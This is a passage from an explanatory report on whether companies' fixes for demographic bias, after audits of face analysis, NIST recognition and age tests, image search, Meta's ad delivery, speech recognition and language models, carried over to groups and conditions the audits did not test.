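*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) then tested the three products on FARFACE, a new set of profile photographs of 6,579 cricketers. The players came from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, which the researchers grouped as the Global North, and from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies, which they grouped as the Global South. They tested only gender classification, in about April 2023.

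The highest and lowest accuracies in the paper's summary come from different photo conditions. Microsoft scored 98.2% on the original photographs, and Face++ scored 38.1% on the same photographs with heavy artificial noise. Microsoft's figure is also higher because 86% of the original photographs show men, whom all three products classified correctly about 99% of the time.

The women's results on the original photographs are more informative. Error rates for female players from the Global North were 3.7% at Microsoft, 4.6% at Amazon and 10.3% at Face++. For female players from the Global South, they were 11.7%, 17.9% and 38.8%. Face++'s error rate for women from the Global South was 38.5 points higher than for men from the Global South. Region is a rough stand-in for skin colour, which the researchers didn't record.

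The same paper lists accuracies on the older photo sets, but these seem to be old results reprinted, because they match the 2021 audit exactly wherever the two can be compared. In these results, Amazon's product was right about gender in 93% of the FairFace photos in which it found a face, compared with 92% for Face++ and 98% for Microsoft's.

### How far each company's repair reached

The next table sets out the error rates on darker-skinned women, or on the nearest group that each study measured.

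| Error rate on women | Microsoft | Amazon | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned, parliamentary portraits, 2018 | 1.5% | 31.4% | 4.1% |
| Darker-skinned, celebrities, 2019 | 0.25% | 0.5% | not tested |
| Black, Chicago portraits, 2021 | 1.0% | 7.7% | about 21% |
| Global South cricketers, about 2023 | 11.7% | 17.9% | 38.8% |

Microsoft's repair clearly carried over to new faces. Its product's error rate stayed near 1% on two sets of women who were not in the Gender Shades dataset, and it was the lowest of the three products on the cricketers. The rise to 11.7% shows that the repair was incomplete.

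Amazon's product also improved on photos other than the parliamentary portraits. Its error rate was 31% on those portraits and later 8% on the Chicago portraits. It is harder to judge how much of this improvement the audit caused, because Amazon began updating the product before the audit's result was public, and the whole field progressed over the next two years.

For Megvii, the evidence suggests a narrow repair. Face++ had a higher error rate on women cricketers from the Global South than the 34.5% it had on darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits before Gender Shades was published. The cricketers may be harder to classify, so this does not show that the product got worse. But if Megvii had thoroughly repaired the fault, Face++ should not have misclassified one in five studio portraits of Black women three years later. Either memorised answers or new training data made up mainly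 of people who resembled the parliamentarians would explain the pattern.

A small repair can carry over much further than that. In the cricketer study, Jaiswal and colleagues also retrained DeepFace, an open program that had classified every man in their test correctly but only half of the women. They used 32 photographs, of two men and two women from each of the eight cricketing sides. On players who were not in those photographs, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 50 points to 5 or less. It also fell from 56 points to 12 on FairFace, from 39 to 11 on the Chicago portraits and from 30 to less than 1 on the celebrities, although the retraining used no photographs from those sets. Calculated from gaps instead of error rates, the transfer ratio is roughly 0.9 for FairFace and 0.6 for Chicago.

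DeepFace answered "male" too readily, which is an unusually simple fault. Moving the threshold between "male" and "female" improved results for women on every set of photographs, but misjudged between 5% and 9% of the men. Face++ made similar errors on the cricketers, getting almost every man right and four in ten Global South women wrong. If the cause was similar too, Megvii could probably have made a much broader repair with little effort.

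### Groups that the audits had left out

These products also worked badly for groups that Gender Shades did not cover. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) summarises a 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues, who tested products from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. IBM and Microsoft had released their repaired classifiers in 2018. All four companies' products did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. More varied training photographs could not have fixed the failure on non-binary people, because the products had only two labels, "male" and "female".

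*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) compared gender classification on photographs of 200 people with Down syndrome and 200 without. Amazon's product correctly classified 85% of males with Down syndrome and 94% of males without it. Clarifai's correctly classified 85% and 97%. Amazon's made no mistakes on women and girls with Down syndrome. All the misclassified males with Down syndrome were children or adolescents, so their age may explain much of the difference. With 100 males in each group, Amazon's difference of nine errors is also close to what chance could produce.

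The difference was larger with a 99% confidence threshold, like the one IBM had used. At that threshold, Amazon's product gave a correct answer for 90% of the males without Down syndrome and 66% of those with it.

### Noisy, blurred and masked faces

In both studies, the Jaiswal teams repeated their tests on deliberately damaged pictures. One filter added random coloured grain, another, called spread, swapped nearby pixels to imitate a blurred camera image, and a third imitated newspaper print.

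On the celebrity photographs, Microsoft's gender gap grew from 1 point to 6.5 with the spread filter and to 36 with coloured grain. Newspaper print had an even larger effect on the Chicago portraits, where the gap reached 11.5 points at Microsoft, 72 at Amazon and 93 at Face++. Black men or Black women were the worst-served group in each result.

Some gaps stayed small only because the products failed on every group. Amazon's product found only 20 of the 1,600 celebrity faces in photographs with coloured grain, so its gender gap was less than 2 points. When the researchers digitally added face masks to the cricketers, Microsoft's accuracy fell from 98% to 51%, while its gap between men and women shrank slightly. Noise did not always hurt women more, since Face++ made more errors on men in the grainy cricketer photographs.

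A product that performs almost equally well across groups on clear pictures can therefore perform very unequally on poor ones. Nobody had tested the 2017 versions on these damaged pictures, so it is unknown whether the repairs helped at all in poor conditions. Some of the damage was also extreme. Jaiswal and colleagues limited the noise on the smaller pictures because at higher settings people could not recognise the faces either.

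### Why the retests stopped

The products became harder to access over these years. According to Raji and colleagues, Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after the 2018 follow-up included it, and IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, months before it left the market. Rondina and colleagues had fewer products to choose from for their study because Microsoft and IBM had withdrawn theirs, and they ruled out Face++ partly because it kept users' images indefinitely.

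Studies published in 2025 and 2026 have largely shifted to open models, which researchers can run themselves. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* tested three open classifiers on AI-generated faces and found that two were least accurate on Black women, with error rates between about 42% and 68%. The third, named after FairFace and trained on its data, was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every racial group tested. Kärkkäinen and Joo found a similar contrast in 2019 on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. Their own classifier was right for 92% of Black women, while one trained on newspaper photographs of mostly white people was right for 43%.

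## What happened where testing was continuous and the test photos were private?

While academics were losing access to commercial face software, the US standards agency NIST kept testing it on photographs that developers never see. Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate of the best products fell by about two-thirds. But they still mistake one West African for another far more often than they mistake one Eastern European for another, and only some companies have clearly reduced that disparity.

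### How NIST runs the tests

A company sends NIST its software in encrypted form. NIST runs it and publishes the results under the company's name. Entry is free and open to developers anywhere, and NIST accepts a new version from each company every four months. The photographs, which come from US government files on visas, immigration, border crossings and arrests, serve as a held-out test.

Face recognition software scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person don't. A false non-match may lock people out of their own phones, while a false match may let a stranger in or link an innocent person to a crime. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Most systems use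 one threshold for everybody, so a group gets more false matches if the software scores its members' faces as more similar to one another.

Both errors can happen in verification, which compares two photographs, and in search, which compares one photograph with a whole database.

### Absolute and relative differences

The error gap is an absolute difference, one rate minus another. It can shrink while the relative difference, one rate divided by another, stays the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives the example of software that is wrong about 2% of men and 4% of women, and a new version that is wrong about 1% of men and 2% of women. The gap halves from two percentage points to one, but the error rate for women is still twice the rate for men.

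If the rates were one and two in a billion, the ratio would hardly matter. The Federation argues for tracking it anyway because a ratio measured on good photographs may hold on poor ones, where errors are common. Ratios are also easier to read when the rates are tiny, as false match rates are.

### From the 2019 baseline to the latest figures

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. They noted that people had been citing studies of gender classification, including Gender Shades, as evidence about face recognition, and wanted to measure recognition directly.

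False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. False matches were most common among West Africans, East Africans and East Asians, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. A few companies, including Idemia, NEC and Toshiba, supplied search software with no detectable disparity in false matches, so large disparities were avoidable even then.

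NIST had been giving developers results by group since 2017, before this baseline was measured. Grother and colleagues thought some developers might have acted on those results, but wrote that developers had a prime incentive to reduce false non-matches overall. Two years of published results by group had therefore not led developers in general to fix the differences between groups.

By January 2025, the best verification software missed 0.13% of true matches, about a third of the 2020 rate, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Errors in searching a database of arrest photographs fell fivefold over the same period. But in NIST's data from March 2025, the ten best verification systems averaged about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to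 35. The most accurate system had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

These results are compatible because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.003% (*FRTE Demographics*). A better algorithm therefore has fewer missed matches but the same overall false match rate, so the threefold improvement doesn't show whether West Africans now get fewer false matches. A customer could use the extra accuracy to raise the threshold, which would reduce false matches for everyone but might leave the ratio about the same.

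It is hard to say whether the ratios have shrunk since 2019, because the two analyses grouped people and chose algorithms differently. The 4.6 for women lies within the earlier range of two to five. Ten ratios can also vary widely around their average, and Grother and colleagues chose not to average across algorithms because a customer normally uses only one. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that the disparities persisted.

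### Successive versions from the same companies

The Federation's appendix covers eight of the 12 companies that produced the 20 most accurate systems, keeping only those that had submitted at least four versions. For each company, it calculates the correlation between time and three false match ratios: West African to Eastern European, female to male, and old to young.

All three ratios tended to fall at Toshiba, Idemia and the Colorado company ROC. They rose at the Chinese company SenseTime. The other four companies had mixed results.

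A correlation measures how steadily a ratio moved, not how far, so a ratio that fell only from 23 to 22 in even steps would have a perfect correlation of −1. Chance could also produce some of these trends. If each ratio were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a company would have a one-in-eight chance of showing a fall in all three. Three of the eight companies did, and at least that many would do so by chance about 7% of the time.

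Brendan Klare, whom Biometric Update's *ROC is the top US firm for age estimation in latest NIST* names as ROC's chief scientist and co-founder, told the Federation that NIST's evaluations had helped the company find and reduce disparities between racial groups. The company has an interest in saying so, but its ratios did fall. Idemia is weaker evidence of the audit's influence because, before the 2019 report appeared, it had already explained publicly how it removed the disparity from its search software. No comparison group can show whether the published results led to these repairs, since every company in the test receives the same kind of results.

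### Do NIST's ratios overstate the difference in use?

Klare also told the Federation that in practice the company finds about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups, far below NIST's ratios. The Federation doesn't say how the company measured this.

Some features of the test could inflate the ratios. Estimates for small groups, such as West African women over 65, are noisy, and dividing one by another adds to the noise. Cameras and lighting may differ between countries. Officials may also have filed some photographs under the wrong name, perhaps more often in some countries than in others, which makes a correct match count as a false one. Wrong names are unlikely to explain the largest ratio, though, because they would have to affect about 2% of the comparisons among older West African women.

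For searches, the make-up of the database could account for much of the disagreement. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that false matches depend partly on how many people from each group the database contains, so its search results don't apply to other databases. Suppose software makes 23 times more false matches per comparison between West Africans than between Eastern Europeans, and confuses people only within their own group. In a database with 15 Eastern Europeans for every West African, a West African would get about 1.5 times as many false matches per search as an Eastern European. With equal numbers the ratio would be 23, and if West Africans outnumbered Eastern Europeans it would be higher. Klare's figure and NIST's could therefore both be right, but a police force couldn't use either to predict the results from its own database.

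### Age estimation

NIST tested age estimation in 2014 and reopened the test in September 2023. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best average error on the same visa photographs had dropped from 4.3 years to 3.1.

Their August 2025 update includes several versions of some companies' software. One test imitates a shop that asks for identification from anyone who looks under 25, and measures how often the software judges a 17-year-old to be 25 or older. The table shows how often this error occurred for boys, by region of birth, with software from two companies.

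| 17-year-old boys judged 25 or older | Neurotechnology, first version | Second version | CyberLink, first version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 84% | 10% | 19% | 5% |
| East Africa | 76% | 12% | 20% | 4% |
| East Asia | 36% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Southeast Asia | 28% | 26% | 11% | 3% |
| South Asia | 20% | 20% | 12% | 3% |
| Eastern Europe | 6% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Neurotechnology's repair was large but narrow. Errors on African boys fell by 64 to 74 points, while errors on the other four groups hardly changed, so the transfer ratio was roughly zero. Girls show the same pattern in the three regions where the report gives comparable figures. The second version's results came out in August 2024, less than three months after the first report, so the company may have begun the work before it saw the published figures. CyberLink's errors at least halved in every region. Both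 companies took the same published test on private photographs, so keeping the photographs private isn't enough to make a repair broad.

Ten companies and one Czech university had submitted more than one version by August 2025. Between their first and latest versions, the gap in this kind of error between girls and boys aged 14 to 17 narrowed at nine of the eleven developers. The ratio between the two rates rose at nine, though four of those rises were small enough to come from rounding. At ROC, errors fell from 7.3% to 4.0% for girls and from 4.1% to 1.3% for boys. The gap shrank from 3.2 points to 2.7, but the ratio rose from 1.8 to 3.1, whereas ROC's ratios in face recognition fell.

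Summary measures of equality can also mislead. NIST publishes the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here, 0 means that all groups have the same error rate. On 17-year-old boys, a Chinese developer's product had one of the most equal scores, 0.15, but misjudged between 34% and 68% of every group. Idemia's latest version had a less equal score, 0.75, but misjudged at most 3% of any group.

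Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that disparities and average errors were falling among the newest submissions. Innovatrics had reduced its average error for East African men and women, and Cognitec for East African women. A year earlier, East African women had been the worst-served group. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, put the average error at 3.3 years for them and 1.8 years for Eastern European men. The article gives no overall figure for the disparities, so it doesn't show how much they have shrunk.

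New laws may have done more than the published test to draw companies to this task. Hanaoka and colleagues say that demand came from laws requiring websites and shops to check ages, which would have given companies a reason to improve without any test. Accuracy had also improved during the nine years when NIST wasn't testing. Entries did grow from six algorithms in May 2024 to 22 in April 2025 and 33 that August, and companies advertise their rankings and come back with new versions. But the test more plausibly affected which faults companies worked on, because its results showed each company where its errors were worst.

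### Companies and photographs outside the tests

Companies choose whether to enter these tests. Microsoft's and Amazon's age estimates had gaps of about 29 points in 2019, and neither company was among the 20 developers in the age test by August 2025. In face recognition, ROC (then Rank One) complained in 2020 that several prominent companies had submitted nothing to the verification test for at least three years, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Companies that expect bad results have a reason not to enter, so the published results are probably better than those of the market as a whole.

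A new rule will keep more weak products out of the record. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, that newcomers to the search test must first reach a minimum accuracy in verification. The products that enter are prototypes, which may differ from what customers buy.

NIST also doesn't test cloud services, which is how Amazon and Megvii sell face matching. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* evaluated five such services, including Amazon's and Megvii's, on recently published web photographs and found lower accuracy for Asian women. The paper also points out that because NIST keeps its test photographs secret, outside experts cannot check them for hidden differences between groups.

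Most of NIST's photographs are posed portraits like those in passports, although its border pictures are rougher. The 2019 study used no internet or surveillance images. Accuracy can fall sharply even in slightly harder conditions. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the software best at matching arrest photographs missed about one true match in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when comparing kiosk pictures with visa photographs.

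The Federation found some evidence that group disparities also grow as photographs get worse, but nobody has a large collection of surveillance images with reliable names and demographic details. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches, mostly of Black people. In some of these cases, the police searched with a blurred or partly hidden face and then failed to check the suspect's alibi. NIST's tests cannot show whether the companies that reduced disparities on portraits also made such arrests less likely.

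## Were search engines, advertising, speech recognition and language models repaired more broadly?

As far as anyone has checked, the repairs mostly did not extend beyond what was audited. Meta's system for evening out who sees housing ads works well for ads declared as housing but has only a slight effect on job and credit ads. Google's image search began showing more women for "CEO" but not for "CEO United States", though there may be an innocent reason for the difference. Speech recognition, language models and image generators are harder to judge because later researchers tested different people, recordings or models from those in the first audits. Most of their results are therefore one-time comparisons, not follow-up audits.

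### Image search and the query "CEO"

In July 2013, researchers collected Google's top 100 image results for each of 45 occupations and compared the share of women in them with US employment statistics. Langston (2015), in *Who's a CEO?*, reported that women made up 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives, and 25% of the authors pictured but 56% of actual authors. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of those pictured and 50% of those in the job. Google's results were not badly wrong in general, since the two figures were within five points of each other for nearly half of the occupations.

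Google later changed its results for "CEO" and some other occupations. Feng and Shah's *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022) states that search engines acted quickly once the study drew attention. But it also cites a 2018 study in which "CEO" still returned mostly white men, so the change may have taken longer than the paper suggests.

Feng and Shah chose ten of the original occupations and searched for each one with and without the words "United States". They collected more than 18,000 images, up to 200 per search, from Google, China's Baidu, South Korea's Naver and Russia's Yandex. To label the gender of the people pictured, they tried Microsoft's product, Face++ and Amazon's Rekognition, which Buolamwini and Raji had audited. They used Rekognition because only its labels agreed well enough with human ones. Paid workers labelled the images from searches where the software found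 too few faces.

According to the University of Washington, where both researchers worked, a Google search for "CEO" now returned about as many women as employment statistics would predict. Adding "United States" to the query returned mostly men. Bing showed the same contrast, and "CEO UK" returned only men in the screenshots from both search engines.

Feng and Shah measured the mismatch with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each gender, the formula multiplies the real share, T, by the logarithm of T ÷ P, where P is the share in the search results. It then adds the two products. They calculated this for the first few images and for progressively longer lists, then averaged the results. A score of zero means a perfect match. The table gives Google's scores for queries that included "United States", before and after the researchers reordered the images with their best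 algorithm.

| Occupation, plus "United States" | Google's order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.189 | 0.055 |
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.021 |
| Cook | 0.149 | 0.017 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| Primary school teacher | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| Nurse | 0.115 | 0.066 |
| Computer programmer | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Police officer | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| Engineer | 0.040 | 0.020 |

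Not all of these scores indicate bias. Feng and Shah also scored an artificial list with equal numbers of men and women in random order. It got 0.066, because the first few items in a shuffled list are rarely balanced. The results for truck drivers, police officers and engineers scored lower. The score for "CEO" is more serious. If 27% of chief executives are women, results with a steady 7 or 8% women would score about 0.17.

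Feng and Shah published the results for Baidu, Naver and Yandex as charts without exact figures. The results from all three differed from the employment statistics when the query included "United States". On all four search engines, adding the phrase changed the share of women, especially among the first 50 images.

Chirag Shah described the usual repair as "whack-a-mole", one problem at a time. This may be true of Google, but the results from the other search engines suggest another explanation. The 2015 study had not named Baidu, Naver or Yandex, and there is no particular reason to think they had patched the query "CEO". If adding "United States" changed their results too, the longer phrase may bring up different pictures. "CEO" alone could return many stock photographs, and Getty Images had started a catalogue of less stereotyped pictures of working women in 2014. "CEO United States"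 could return more portraits of people who run famous companies. Women held 6% of chief executive posts at the large companies in the S&P 500, according to *Fairness in Image Search* (2023), which is close to the 7 or 8% estimated above.

Nobody measured Google's results for "CEO United States" in 2013, so the transfer ratio can't be calculated. Those results may have improved somewhat or not at all.

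A broader repair was possible. The researchers' reordering algorithm lowered the score for all ten occupations, and it would work for any job with known employment figures, as long as every picture had a gender label. Random shuffling helped much less. The strongest version reduced the score for "CEO United States" only from 0.172 to 0.144.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné reported that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. In January 2018, Wired tested the app on a large collection of animal pictures. The app found pandas and poodles, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". When the New York Times tested it in 2023, the app still could not find gorillas.

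Google had therefore withdrawn part of the feature. This reliably prevents the insult, but users lost a search that had worked for real gorillas. Outsiders also can't tell whether the underlying software still confuses the two.

Google Translate used to turn a gender-neutral Turkish sentence about a doctor into "he is a doctor". *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that Google began to offer both "she" and "he" versions and promised to do the same for more languages. This repair could cover every occupation, but finding out how consistently it works would require a re-test.

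### Meta's advertising system

When an advertiser pays Meta to show an ad to a large audience, Meta's software decides which members of that audience see it. In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this with pairs of ads aimed at the same people. The ads in a pair reached audiences that differed by race and gender, although the researchers had not asked for this. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found skewed delivery of job ads in 2021 and of education ads in 2024.

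Meta's first repair did not work well. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, Meta changed the tools that advertisers use to choose an audience. A later audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the audiences were still demographically biased, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

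In 2022 Meta settled a case brought by the US Department of Justice and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The system compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to the people eligible to see this ad. The other is the group's share of the times that Meta has shown this particular ad, which advertisers call impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

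variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible shares.

Meta's software holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a rating of the ad's quality. The new system raises or lowers the bid so that the mix of people who see an ad, by race and gender, is closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement requires a variance between the two of no more than 10% by race on 81% of ads, and by gender on 91.7%. The settlement covers only housing ads, but Meta voluntarily extended the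 system to employment and credit ads.

Imana and colleagues could turn the repair on and off, which few auditors can do. They ran each ad in two versions and declared only one of them to be a housing ad, which activates the repair. General progress in Meta's software therefore cannot explain the difference between the two versions. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They showed these to balanced groups of Black and white people, and of men and women, from North Carolina's voter records. Each ad cost $20 and ran for a day.

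The system clearly worked on ads declared as housing. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, including 15 where it fell below 5%. The system had less to repair by gender, because the variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads.

These figures depend on an estimate of the true eligible shares, which outsiders cannot see. Imana and colleagues used the average delivery of the ads with the system switched on, which was 42% Black and 58% white. An ad close to that average therefore gets a low variance, even if the average is wrong. They attribute the uneven split to differences in the share of voters in each group whom Meta could match to an account. The estimate doesn't affect the basic result that delivery became much more consistent.

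They then declared the hair product ad as an employment ad and as a credit ad, and repeated each test on three audiences.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Black users' share of delivery | Distance from 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Not in a special category | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

At the midpoint of each range, the system moved the housing version by 19 points and the employment and credit versions by 5, a transfer ratio of about 0.26. This rough figure comes from a single product ad, and the ranges are consistent with any ratio from zero to about 0.5. It is still good evidence that the repair was narrow, because Meta had already built the system and said it used the same one for all three categories. Meta may have set looser targets where the law did not require any.

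The two university ads were also still skewed by race when the researchers left off the housing label. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had published their audit of education ads only the year before, so Meta had little time to respond.

Even for housing, the repair helped people less than the variance suggests. The settlement measures variance by impressions, the number of times an ad is shown, rather than by the number of people who see it. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance by gender is zero. In the experiments, switching on the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. For the hair product ad, both groups being compared lost exposure in four of six experiments.

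This loss was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split the same $20 equally among four separate campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

The settlement also allows Meta to leave out some ads, and it counts small and large campaigns equally. In Imana and colleagues' data on about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% of campaigns accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race by adjusting only the smaller campaigns, leaving most of what people see unchanged. There is no evidence that Meta does this, but the published compliance figures couldn't rule it out.

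### Speech recognition after the 2020 audit

Auditors of speech recognition software measure its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%.

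Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the software had trouble with the sounds of African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak to differing degrees. Missing words did not explain the gap, because the software's vocabulary contained at least 98% of the words that either Black or white speakers used, and the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases.

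Poor recordings may also have contributed to the racial gap. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, point out that interviewers used tape recorders in Princeville, North Carolina, one of the 2020 study's three sites for Black speakers. OpenAI's openly available speech model, Whisper, got 56% of the words wrong in the Princeville interviews, but 29% wrong for Black residents in a professionally recorded documentary about the same town. In the 2020 study, error rates for Black speakers in Rochester, New York, whose interviews were recorded digitally, were close to those for white speakers. But the Rochester speakers also used the fewest features of African American English, so the effect of dialect is hard to separate from the effect of tape. A product that only got better at handling poor recordings could appear to have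 repaired a racial disparity.

Companies noticed the problem. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Amazon researchers Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues described ways to find and help badly served groups of speakers. *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI based Whisper's text-cleaning software on steps from the 2020 study. OpenAI also tested Whisper on the public collection that contained the study's interviews with Black speakers, but it published only overall error rates, which can't show a disparity.

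That collection has become less useful as a held-out test. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used part of it to train software that finds African American English in other recordings, so that it could be added to a speech recogniser's training data.

The closest thing to a re-test is *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which tested systems from four of the five companies in 2022. The 16 speakers, all from Washington State, read single words in a fixed sentence. Four were African American, four white, four ChicanX (of Mexican descent) and four from the Yakama, a Native American people.

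| Word error rate, 2022 | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Scott and colleagues found that the gap between African American and white speakers was 10 points at Apple and Google, 2 at Amazon and zero at IBM. These figures suggest that the disparities varied by product, although the paper concluded that they were consistent across all four. IBM's results are not good evidence of a narrow repair, even though its product did well for African American speakers and badly for ChicanX speakers. Each group had only four people, so one unusual voice could move an average by several points, and nobody had tested IBM's product on these groups and sentences before.

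The average gap of 5 points is much smaller than the 16 points found in 2020, but this isn't good evidence of a repair, because the smaller gap comes from people reading word lists and the larger one from interviews. Error rates depend heavily on the task. Amazon's product had error rates of 7 to 13% on the word lists, but *Decoding disparities* found an average of 59% on conversations between nurses and patients at home.

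More recent tests have similar limits. *Dialect Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, a student poster by Gregg, Aryal and Washington (2026), found a statistically significant difference in Microsoft's error rates between standard and African American English. The two kinds of speech came from separate collections, so differences in recording could again explain part of the gap.

Mei and colleagues tested six speech recognition services, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's, on recordings of 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 216 people without a language disorder. All six had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. Microsoft's had the highest error rates, 17% for people with aphasia and 9% for the others, although it had been the most accurate product in the 2020 audit. The disparity remained when the researchers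 matched the two groups by age, gender, education and ethnicity. No earlier test of these services used the same recordings, so it is unknown whether they had been improving for people with aphasia.

Two teams of researchers tried to repair Whisper by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model a little further on selected examples, and got very different results. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on the interviews with Black speakers and reduced its average error rate from 34% to 27% on other parts of the same collection. But its error rate on the Princeville documentary rose from 29% to 82%, which gives a transfer ratio of about −7. Dialect alone probably doesn't explain such a large failure. The model may have adapted too closely to the sound or format of the interviews.

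Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, had more success. They studied an online tutoring service that uses Whisper to transcribe lessons and a second program to give tutors feedback on their teaching. Whisper was less accurate for Black tutors, which led the feedback program to make more mistakes about them. In human transcripts, the Black tutors used more of the recommended teaching techniques than the white tutors, but this advantage disappeared in Whisper's transcripts. Fine-tuning on Black tutors' speech reduced both the transcription gap and its effect on the feedback but removed neither, so the repair helped at least one use beyond transcription.

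### Language models and prejudice about dialect

Language models can avoid insulting a group by name and still judge its members negatively. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted an old linguistics experiment in which listeners hear the same speaker use two dialects and rate the speaker each time. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard English and asked about the writer of each text.

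The models responded with comparatively positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but their responses were much more negative when only the dialect hinted at the writer's race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback on their answers.

This looks like a narrow repair of open prejudice. But Hofmann and colleagues compared different models at one time rather than one model before and after a repair, so they could not show what the training had changed. *Dialect vs Demographics* also points to causes unrelated to any response to audits. African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, and the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots are about 4% less accurate on texts in that dialect.

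Tests published in 2026 still found covert prejudice, which was stronger when a model compared texts in two dialects directly (*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026)). An audit that shows the model one text at a time could therefore underestimate the problem. That study measured stereotypes, not actual decisions.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested judgements about housing. They included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which earlier audits of covert prejudice had left out, as well as standard American and African American English. They found bias related both to the race a dialect suggests and to its social prestige. A developer who trained a model only to respect African American English could therefore miss some of the people affected. Neither study repeated the 2024 test on an updated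 version of the same model.

### Simple and realistic hiring tests

Hiring is a useful case because researchers can change an applicant's name without changing the qualifications. In earlier simple tests, telling language models not to discriminate had seemed to remove demographic bias from their hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

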